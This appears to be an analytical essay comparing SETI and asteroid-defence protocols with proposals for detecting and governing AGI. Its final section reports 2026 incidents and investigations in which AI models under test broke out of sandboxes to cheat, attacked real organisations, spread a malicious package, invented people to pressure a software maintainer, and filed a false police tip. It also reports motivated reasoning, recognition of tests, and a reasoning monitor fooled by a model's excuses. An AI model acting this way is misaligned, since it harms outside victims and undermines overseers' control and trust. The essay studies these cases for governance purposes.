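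SMPAG set up a group in February 2016 to advise it on legal issues (SMPAG 2021). In *Legal Issues in Planetary Defense*, their slides for SMPAG's discussion of the subject, Drube and Harris had asked at what level of the UN national representatives could authorise a deflection, and whether a state acting in self-defence would need authorisation at all. Neither question has an agreed answer. A nuclear explosion might be the only way to stop some asteroids, but a 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in space. The Security Council could try to permit one through a binding resolution, but any permanent member could veto it.

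SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (October 2025) lists the plan for a credible threat as a draft and the study of the nuclear option as a compilation of existing literature. Ten of the twenty member agencies, including those of China, Russia and Japan, had not appointed anyone to the legal group, even after an asteroid was estimated to have a 3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Some may not have had a lawyer available.

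### What the comparison supports

Asteroid planning is far more definite than SETI's on the steps up to warning governments, as one would expect if a real hazard leads to better plans. But the two are almost equally vague about who decides what to do next, so a known hazard is evidently not enough to settle that question. This fits the view that states avoid committing themselves in advance, but does not prove it, because no government has yet faced an asteroid that was likely to hit. A 50 per cent chance of impact might produce an agreement quickly.

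The hazard's existence only partly explains why the better half of the plan is strong. An asteroid is also measurable. Three centres using separate methods calculated similar probabilities from the same observations, and this kind of agreement makes a numerical threshold workable. Nobody can similarly calculate the chance that a signal is alien. An asteroid also has no intentions, so planners need not worry about how it will react to a warning or an attempt to move it. Nobody stood to make money from reaching 2024 YR4 first or hiding what they knew, which made it easy for observers to share their data.

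AI systems exist, but they have none of these other advantages. Their dangers are hard to measure, they can respond to what people do, and the companies that know most about them are competing to sell them.

The asteroid rules that worked in 2025 were also easy to follow. Astronomers had to send a notice and a UN office had to forward it, and no government had to give up any freedom of action. SMPAG's threshold was harder to act on, since mission planning takes staff and money, and it was the one rule its members chose not to act on.

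## Proposals to copy SETI's procedures for artificial general intelligence

Asteroid warnings work partly because astronomers agree on what they are measuring. Nobody has a comparable measure for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Two proposals would try to create one by following SETI's example, but for nearly opposite reasons.

Daniel Castro made the earlier proposal in *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, published in 2023 by the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. He feared that alarmed governments would hold back useful technology. Some people wanted a panel on AI safety like the one on climate change, but Castro thought research on AGI was too immature to support it. Others wanted an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, which he thought would wrongly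 treat AI as a kind of nuclear weapon. He argued that both would have governments managing AGI before anyone knew whether it was possible. An alien invasion is also hypothetical and potentially catastrophic, but the possibility has not paralysed policy on radio, space or defence.

Castro's alternative is a Search for Artificial General Intelligence (SAGI) Institute, modelled on the SETI Institute, which began in 1984 with money from NASA and private donors. It would seek agreement on the signs of AGI, how to test for it, what levels it might have, and what researchers should do if they find it. Companies and universities could volunteer to cooperate and report their results. The institute would be a global clearinghouse for evidence, and whistleblowers could report researchers who were hiding something. He hoped that American and Chinese scientists could work together on it, as American and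 Soviet scientists had searched for aliens during the Cold War.

Castro's argument implies fairly directly that governments should add no restrictions until the institute finds AGI, though he never says so outright. He complains about managing AGI too early, and the institute's purpose is to alert the world when a new level of risk management becomes necessary. In the meantime, he would let safety research continue, along with ordinary regulation of products such as self-driving cars and medical software.

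The AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik proposed a "SETI for AGI" because they thought people were preparing too little for AGI. Their essay is one of three in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published in April 2025. They complain that companies study the safety and social effects of AGI only as far as their leaders see fit, while universities lack the resources. Their programme would define AGI and then develop ways to measure it. It would model its checks of AGI claims on how astronomers assess a candidate signal at several facilities. Internationally recognised protocols would then cover safety, openness and ethical questions, including whether the new intelligence was a form of life and what rights it had.

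Begoli and Sadovnik concede that the analogy "can go only so far". People will make AGI, probably gradually, so detecting it could take years or decades, whereas contact with aliens is outside our control and could be sudden. This difference weakens the analogy more than they acknowledge, because SETI's rules on reporting and replying start from a confirmed detection. If AGI emerges gradually, someone has to decide when it counts as detected.

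### What would count as a detection

SETI researchers look for signals that nature does not produce. Checking a candidate signal may take a year, as it did with blc1, but whether aliens sent it is a question of fact. People can agree on everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

The criteria for AGI now in use differ widely. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the definition in OpenAI's charter, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the one in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026), in The Free Press Journal, reports the views of Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. On 25 November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before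 2028 a 65% shot*.

| Who | Criterion | Has it arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's president thinks AGI is here |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's 2023 agreement | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | Neither company has announced it |
| Amodei | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Expected in two to three years, as of January 2025 |
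| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Expected in two to three years, as of October 2026 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive things people typically can | 65 per cent likely before 2028 |

Even the two DeepMind founders are forecasting different events. Legg's standard is what an ordinary person can do, while Hassabis's is the full range of human abilities, including things that only a few people have ever done. A system could therefore meet Legg's standard and fail Hassabis's for years, and an institute that had to announce "AGI detected" would need to choose between them.

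Repeating a system's tests at a second laboratory would not settle whether it is AGI if people accept the scores but disagree about the definition. Suppose a system scores 98 out of 100 in mathematics, 92 in programming and 35 in learning an unfamiliar job from a few days' instruction, for an average of 75. It qualifies if AGI means an average of at least 70, but not if AGI means at least 70 in every subject.

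Hassabis has proposed something closer to a narrowband signal, which he calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Success would be hard to explain away and could confirm an extraordinary ability. But developers would be testing a specially trained system, not the one a company was about to release, so we would learn more about a training method than about a product. Failure would not mean much, since nearly every person would fail too. The test would also be a poor warning of danger, because a system might be dangerous long before it could pass.

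Castro's suggestion of different levels of AGI is more promising than a single threshold. Each level could have its own consequence, as the thresholds for asteroid warnings do. But once the levels are specific enough to use, it hardly matters which of them is called AGI. For example, a rule about systems that can break into well-defended computers needs a test of that ability, whether or not such systems count as AGI.

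The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 illustrates the difference. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen took the company to mean that Astra probably marked the beginning of AGI. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI was not officially calling it that, although Brockman personally thought "we're there". Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". At the same launch, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and there was no such confusion about what that meant. Outsiders have reason to want a second opinion, since OpenAI wrote the threshold and applied it to its own product, but they know what they would be checking.

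### Measuring a system that can prepare for the test

Begoli and Sadovnik propose using IQ tests as a baseline and adding tests of creative problem-solving, rapid learning, reasoning and goal-directed behaviour. They warn that psychologists designed such tests for humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do fairly well on others, so a few hours of questions can indicate a much wider range of abilities. A machine may score very highly on an IQ test and still fail at much simpler tasks, or have abilities that no human test covers.

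A developer can also train a system on the test. Companies compete on published benchmarks, and test questions can end up in training data by accident, whereas aliens presumably do not design their transmitters to pass astronomers' tests. Testers could guard against this by rewording problems or setting new ones that need the same skill, much as the blc1 team searched for lookalike signals.

An institute could protect its tests by keeping the questions secret, but this would conflict with the Declaration's rule on publishing data and methods. As a compromise, the institute could publish each set of questions after using it. This would be more expensive because the institute would always need new ones.

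### Who can check a developer's claim

Both proposals overstate how organised SETI is. Begoli and Sadovnik describe an expert group that verifies candidate signals against established criteria. No such group exists, and discoverers arrange their own checks. This works reasonably well because anyone with a suitable telescope can look for the same signal if it lasts.

Examining an unreleased AI model requires the developer's cooperation, which Castro's scheme would make voluntary. The record of voluntary testing is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in August 2025. A year later, they abandoned a further deal after it had reached the contract stage, according to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026). Ehsan goes too far in concluding that the collapse reveals a trap no voluntary safety agreement can escape, since the same two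 companies had already tested each other's models once. But an institute that depends on companies' goodwill could lose access when a model was most worth examining.

Brockman pointed to a US government review of Astra, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the review is voluntary and explicitly gives the government no power to approve a model in advance. Europe has no check before release.

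The channel for whistleblowers is the best part of Castro's proposal, and he did not get it from SETI. The SETI Declaration has no such channel and has less need of one, because a rival observatory could rediscover a signal that someone had hidden. A model on a company's private computers may be known only to the company's employees. They would need legal protection as well as a place to report, and Castro's article doesn't discuss how they would get that protection.

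### The expert panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

OpenAI agreed, for commercial reasons, to let outsiders judge whether it had built AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and for years their contract would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. That gave OpenAI a motive to declare AGI early and Microsoft a motive to deny it.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement under which "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration by the company that it had achieved AGI. As TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* pointed out, OpenAI could no longer settle the matter by itself. But the announcement described the panel's task in a single sentence. It named no members and did not explain who would choose them, what definition they would apply, how long they could take, or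 whether they would publish their reasons. The panel also could not start an inquiry itself, so it would have nothing to verify if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it.

The panel's verdict would have changed who owned and paid for what, but it would not have required anyone to pause development, notify a government or add a safety test. The agreement did mention "appropriate safety guardrails" for Microsoft's use of models developed after AGI, without defining them.

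Six months later OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that mentions neither AGI nor the panel. The table compares the terms.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
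| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Where customers can get OpenAI's models | Mostly on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

The payments, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20 per cent of revenue, now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. As late as February 2026, the two companies had jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The contract is not public, so the provision on research methods could in principle survive. But *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman told reporters in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger,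 and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The panel is almost certainly defunct, and never received a declaration to judge.

By the time Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era, the October terms no longer applied, and the claim had no financial consequences for OpenAI or Microsoft. If the terms had still applied, Microsoft would have wanted to know at once whether he was making a formal declaration, and the panel might have had to rule on it. The timing is awkward for anyone who hoped that companies would submit such claims to outside experts. Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

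Microsoft and OpenAI preferred fixed dates and a cap to an expert verdict on AGI, even though billions of dollars depended on the definition, they had good lawyers, and only the two of them had to agree. They had business reasons, since OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds and both companies wanted predictability. But governments would also have difficulty agreeing on whether AGI had been reached, with far more parties involved. They could also write rules that take effect or come up for review on a given date, regardless of what anyone thinks of the latest model.

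### Waiting for a detection

An alarm is useful only if it goes off early enough. If people learn of a danger at time d, the harm could begin at time h, and they need a period r to respond, then they need

h − d > r

The asteroid 2024 YR4 was discovered nearly eight years before its possible impact. SETI can wait for certainty because, on most assumptions, very little happens in the meantime.

With AI, h can come before d. A model that helps criminals break into hospital computers does harm whether or not it qualifies as AGI, and AI systems entered real organisations' computers during tests in 2026 though no panel had certified them as AGI. When h comes first, the left-hand side of the inequality is negative, and even the most efficient response cannot make up for it. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter* (Garrett, 2024) makes a similar point about war. Long before any machine becomes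 superintelligent, rival states may put AI in charge of weapons and rapid military decisions, and a conflict could escalate faster than anyone intended.

Castro's plan partly allows for this, because he would keep regulating products. That covers products such as cars and medical devices, which already have regulators. It is less clear what product regulation would cover when the product is a general-purpose model that customers can use for almost anything.

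Castro's plan also rested on his claim that the models of the time "are not the ones provoking fears about an existential threat". In 2023 this was a fair description of most of the debate, which concerned future systems, but it is hard to maintain after 2026. Astra may pose no threat to human survival, but its maker has put it in the highest category of cyber risk, and the maker's president believes it is AGI. On Castro's own terms, the world should now be finding out whether the time for stricter risk management has come, but nobody has built the institute that was supposed to answer that question.

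The best argument for waiting is that early rules may be bad. Hassabis has said that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", and people who wrote detailed rules for the AI of 2023 would have had to rewrite many of them by now. Kanchwala reports that in the same month Hassabis also warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their safety standards. The two statements are compatible if he means that security standards must be raised now but rules for AGI can wait. That policy would differ from Castro's because some measures would not depend on a detection.

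Begoli and Sadovnik want protocols in place before AGI appears, which avoids the worst of the delay. The protocols would still need a starting point, and a company can easily pass it, as the Astra launch shows. On the day OpenAI announced the model, the company's president suggested that AGI had arrived, and paying customers were due to receive the model within a week. SETI's no-reply rule depends on detection coming before any conversation. The equivalent moment for AI comes while the company is still testing the model internally, before the public has access, so an AGI protocol that began with a public announcement would start too late for containment.

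### An argument from the silent sky

Garrett, who chairs the SETI Committee, has drawn a different lesson for AI from his field. His 2024 paper starts from the lack of any detection, rather than from the post-detection rules. One explanation for this is a "Great Filter", an obstacle that stops nearly all life from becoming a civilisation others can see. Garrett suggests that AI may be that obstacle, because civilisations would develop superintelligent machines within a few decades, well before they could settle other planets, and would then have nowhere else to survive a catastrophe.

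He estimates the consequences with the Drake equation, which gives the number of civilisations in the galaxy now transmitting by radio:

N = R\* · fp · ne · fl · fi · ft · L

R\* is the rate at which stars form, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of suitable planets per star with planets. Astronomers know these fairly well, and their product is about 0.1 a year. The next three terms are the fractions of suitable planets that develop life, then intelligence, then advanced technology. Optimists put the product of these three at about 0.1 as well, so N is roughly 0.01 × L, where L is the number of years a civilisation transmits. If AI ends most civilisations after 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time, which could include ours. Garrett concludes that we should expect the silence, and that humanity urgently needs strict global regulation of AI.

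Garrett's hypothesis fits the silence, but so do many others. He notes that biologists put the three middle fractions many orders of magnitude lower. If their product were one in ten million, N would be only 0.01 even if civilisations lasted a million years, and we would be alone whether or not AI destroys civilisations. The silence is also a weak test of L. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, the optimistic figures would give a hundred of them across the galaxy, and today's telescopes, which see only a small patch of sky at a time, would probably have missed those too.

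The main objection is that AI might destroy its makers but leave a machine civilisation that should also be visible, as Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) observes. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) had already stated the objection in its title. Machines tolerate long journeys better than living things do, and Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, estimates that they would need little energy. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. It could cross the galaxy in some ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age, so one old machine civilisation that chose to spread would have had time to reach us. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) likewise holds that a filter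 cannot explain the silence if it strikes after a civilisation has built self-copying probes, because the probes would keep operating.

Katja Grace's *SIA says AI is no big threat* goes further and treats the silence as evidence against an AI takeover of this kind. If civilisations at our stage usually launched machines that transformed everything within reach, our part of the universe should already look transformed. It doesn't, so either very few civilisations get as far as we have, or most of those that do fail before they can spread. Grace applies the self-indication assumption, a disputed principle that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist in our position. This supports the second possibility and so makes a future expansion of AI less likely. The conclusion is not reassuring, because something else would then have to stop us from spreading.

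Garrett recognises that machines would be well suited to space, and he infers from their absence that the filter must end the machines' civilisation too. That is plausible in one of his scenarios, where AI in military systems sets off a nuclear war before anyone has built machines that can maintain themselves. It is much harder to believe that a superintelligence capable of eliminating its makers would always perish soon afterwards. The more plausible version of his argument therefore concerns weapons and fairly ordinary AI, and addressing that danger does not require anyone to detect AGI.

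Garrett's call for regulation doesn't depend on any of this and would be stronger without it, because there is direct evidence about what AI systems do but none about any that other civilizations may have built. He also doubts that effective regulation is achievable, calling it "very difficult, if not impossible" because states would bend the rules and the technology would advance faster than the rules. His own committee's Declaration is voluntary, which makes it a poor model for the strict global measures he wants.

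*SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) describes a 1971 meeting about aliens at which American and Soviet scientists debated whether AI would revolutionise the world or destroy it. Charbonneau connects the field's interest in such threats with its Cold War origins, when scientists had good reason to wonder how long a technological civilisation could last. Garrett's paper belongs to that tradition. It offers the supposed fate of other civilisations as a warning, but the warning adds little to the paper's assumption that they would build AI as we are building it and misjudge it as we might.

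## The AI incidents of 2026 measured against SETI's rules

Between January and July 2026, AI models being tested at two companies and a government institute attacked computers or people outside the tests. The researchers in charge had to work out what had happened and decide whom to tell and whether to continue. SETI's Declaration covers much the same decisions, though no astronomer has yet had to make them about a confirmed detection. The AI cases show which of the Declaration's duties people perform anyway and which fit AI badly. They can't show whether its rules work, because nobody involved was following it.

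The first case became public on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls it the first publicly known incident of its kind and says the models did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

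The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations by versions of its Claude model. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the case that later worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. A fourth break-in became known in August.

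The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different problem, because it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

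Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed in October with milder cases. Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and submitted a form it should not have.

### Independent verification

The Declaration asks discoverers to have a second organisation check a finding before calling it confirmed. The test logs recorded the AI break-ins, so nobody doubted that they had happened, but the explanation for them needed checking, and Anthropic's first one did not last.

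In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It reasoned that the models had wrong information about where they were, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real computers as part of the exercise. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) withdrew this account six weeks later. After rereading the logs, rerunning the models from points in those logs and examining their internal activity, the company concluded that Mythos 5 had explained away considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. The company also regretted making strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said it believed.

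The July post described it as somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three models stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When Anthropic reran that model, it continued the attack in most runs, so the original result may have been luck.

Anthropic made these corrections itself, but outsiders had a part in them. The company had agreed to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a batch that their first search had missed, which included the fourth break-in. The agreement gave METR an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and it allowed Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.

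Two investigations of the UK case, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), came out on the same day in October. Each organisation had something to defend, since Anthropic had made the model and UK AISI had designed the test, and they discussed their findings during the investigations. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigators would be. UK AISI is also giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

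Outside accounts can differ a good deal from a company's own. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also examined OpenAI's incident. One reader of both reports, the blogger thezvi (2026), wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that he was disappointed by OpenAI's, which he thought left the most important questions mostly unanswered, and found METR's far more alarming.

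However, the independence of an outside review depends on the terms of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed a different Anthropic document for METR. They worked from the document alone, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Still, an astronomer who checks a colleague's signal with a second telescope doesn't need the colleague's permission to publish.

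### Prompt disclosure

The table shows how long it took to find and report four of the cases.

| Incident | Happened | Found | Those affected told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins by Claude models | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| UK institute's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
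| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Where the date of discovery is known, publication followed within six to eleven days, which is quick compared with the year the blc1 team needed to publish its conclusion. Nearly all the delay came before discovery, when nobody knew that anything had happened. Neither of the two hacked organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion.

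In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was the police department's page for unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form there and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it.

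Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. A rule modelled on the Declaration would have covered only the nine days, because its duty to report begins with a confirmed detection. To cover the first 72, the rule would also need a duty to look. SETI has the same gap, as the harmless eighteen-month delay in finding blc1 showed.

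The UK institute found its incident fastest because its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had been going on since 25 July. The institute acknowledges that it had only general monitoring, and that monitoring the test itself in real time could have caught the model sooner.

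### A named recipient

An astronomer with a confirmed detection can look up whom to notify, but the AI developers mostly had to decide for themselves. Anthropic told the company that had built the tests, the organisations its models had broken into, and the managers of the software repository. In October it also briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. The UK institute went to GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the model had left behind and warn the users the model had contacted.

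These lists sensibly begin with the people who had been wronged. The Declaration has no such category because receiving a signal injures nobody, but leaving it out of an AI rule would be a serious omission. A company could promptly inform the UN Secretary-General, a list of scientific bodies and the press without telling a hacked firm, which would go on using stolen passwords.

The public learned less than the victims did. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's police chose to identify themselves, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* carried their statement the day the report came out. Residents served by the other agencies have to rely on those agencies to identify themselves too.

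### Holding back until others are consulted

SETI's no-reply rule asks everyone to stay silent until international consultations have had an outcome. The AI developers paused some of their work several times at short notice. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its review began. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI was taking a two-week pause from some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

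OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

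These measures are more concrete than anything in the no-reply rule, but each company could resume work without outside agreement once it decided it had fixed the problem. This is defensible because each company knows its own systems best, the pause was meant to repair them, and talks at the UN could have taken years. Stopping also needs no consultation, since it harms no one outside the company.

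Restarting is different, because outsiders share the risk while the company bears most of the losses from waiting. The unilateralist's curse also applies, because the developer least worried about the danger restarts first and puts pressure on the rest. Anthropic acknowledges something like this when it asks for a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to the pace of AI development. No organisation exists that could coordinate this, and neither company offered to wait until one did.

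The no-reply rule also assumes that people can refrain from contact while they deliberate. In the UK test, the model was writing to strangers before the institute knew it had a decision to make. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to not replying is containment, which has to be in place before the test starts.

### Preserved and shared data

The companies benefited from keeping records. Anthropic could identify a break-in from January because it still had the transcripts in August. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts, then widened the search to roughly 481 million. An initial filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to read, and Anthropic found no further cases as severe as the four. The UK institute began a similar search of about 40,000 stored samples, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

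Sharing was more limited. Anthropic released one full transcript, from the incident involving Mythos 5 and the software repository, so that others could check its analysis. It held back the rest to protect the organisations its models had attacked. In the UK case, a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted versions.

SETI's preference for open data is sound for a repeating signal that anyone could record, but it would be too strong here. A transcript of a successful break-in may contain working passwords, private data, and instructions for doing it again. Graded access is a reasonable substitute as long as some of the people with full access don't work for the developer. Otherwise, outsiders can judge the company's conclusions only by the passages it has selected.

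### Protection of those who report

The Declaration's provisions on protecting researchers mainly concern harassment by strangers. The dispute at OpenAI concerned the institution itself.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's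 messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The published statements don't show who is right. A company may legitimately dismiss people who mishandle its valuable secrets, and sharing information with an evaluator can both breach policy and help safety. Either way, other employees now have reason to wonder what they may tell an outside reviewer. Anthropic's agreement with METR resolves this in advance for one investigation by permitting staff to share confidential information.

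The law offers limited help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the gravest risks if they report a serious danger. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to act. A disclosure to METR, a private organisation, would apparently fall outside it.

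### Replaying the incident

Researchers who have an AI model can return it to the point just before it misbehaved, change the information it is given, and see what it does, but astronomers cannot make an alien transmitter repeat its signal under different conditions.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues did this for the UK institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it took them for a fictional character in the test. In its working notes, the model had called its targets "personas".

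A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue its task, with another program simulating the outside world's responses so that nothing reached the internet, or stopped it and asked whether an attack would harm anyone.

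After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. But when it was left to continue the task, it went on attacking in every sample the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

So the model's excuse that it thought the maintainer was fictional explains little, because the information that changed its answers did not change its actions. Five of the six other models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause harm. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

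The researchers also examined the reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 noticed, for example, that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with this. For any piece of evidence E,

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | simulated) / P(E | real)

Many human programmers use AI assistants and keep such files. If the file is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds should not change. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness would also have produced some mistakes favouring a real maintainer. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The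 institute found that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to get on with the task.

The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a one-off. In each, a model had a permitted target but could also attack an unrelated party. The table shows how often eight models went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to the unrelated party.

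| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The low figures are only partly reassuring. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for stopping, so they might go further if an attack were easier. Anthropic's newer models mostly gave the right reason, that the attack was harmful or out of bounds, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

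SETI can re-examine a recorded radio signal without changing it, but an AI model may act differently when it detects a replay. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. The researchers therefore left it out of the replay of the original incident, although they note that its attacks broke its instructions in any case. Much of the rest of the analysis relies on what models write in their reasoning, which may not reflect what drives them.

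Anthropic ran the same kind of experiment on its own incidents and got similar results. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The two models had done similar things for different reasons, which might not have been clear from the logs alone.

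Anthropic also tested whether an automated monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it, too, accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Live monitors that block harmful actions reliably caught the same behaviour.

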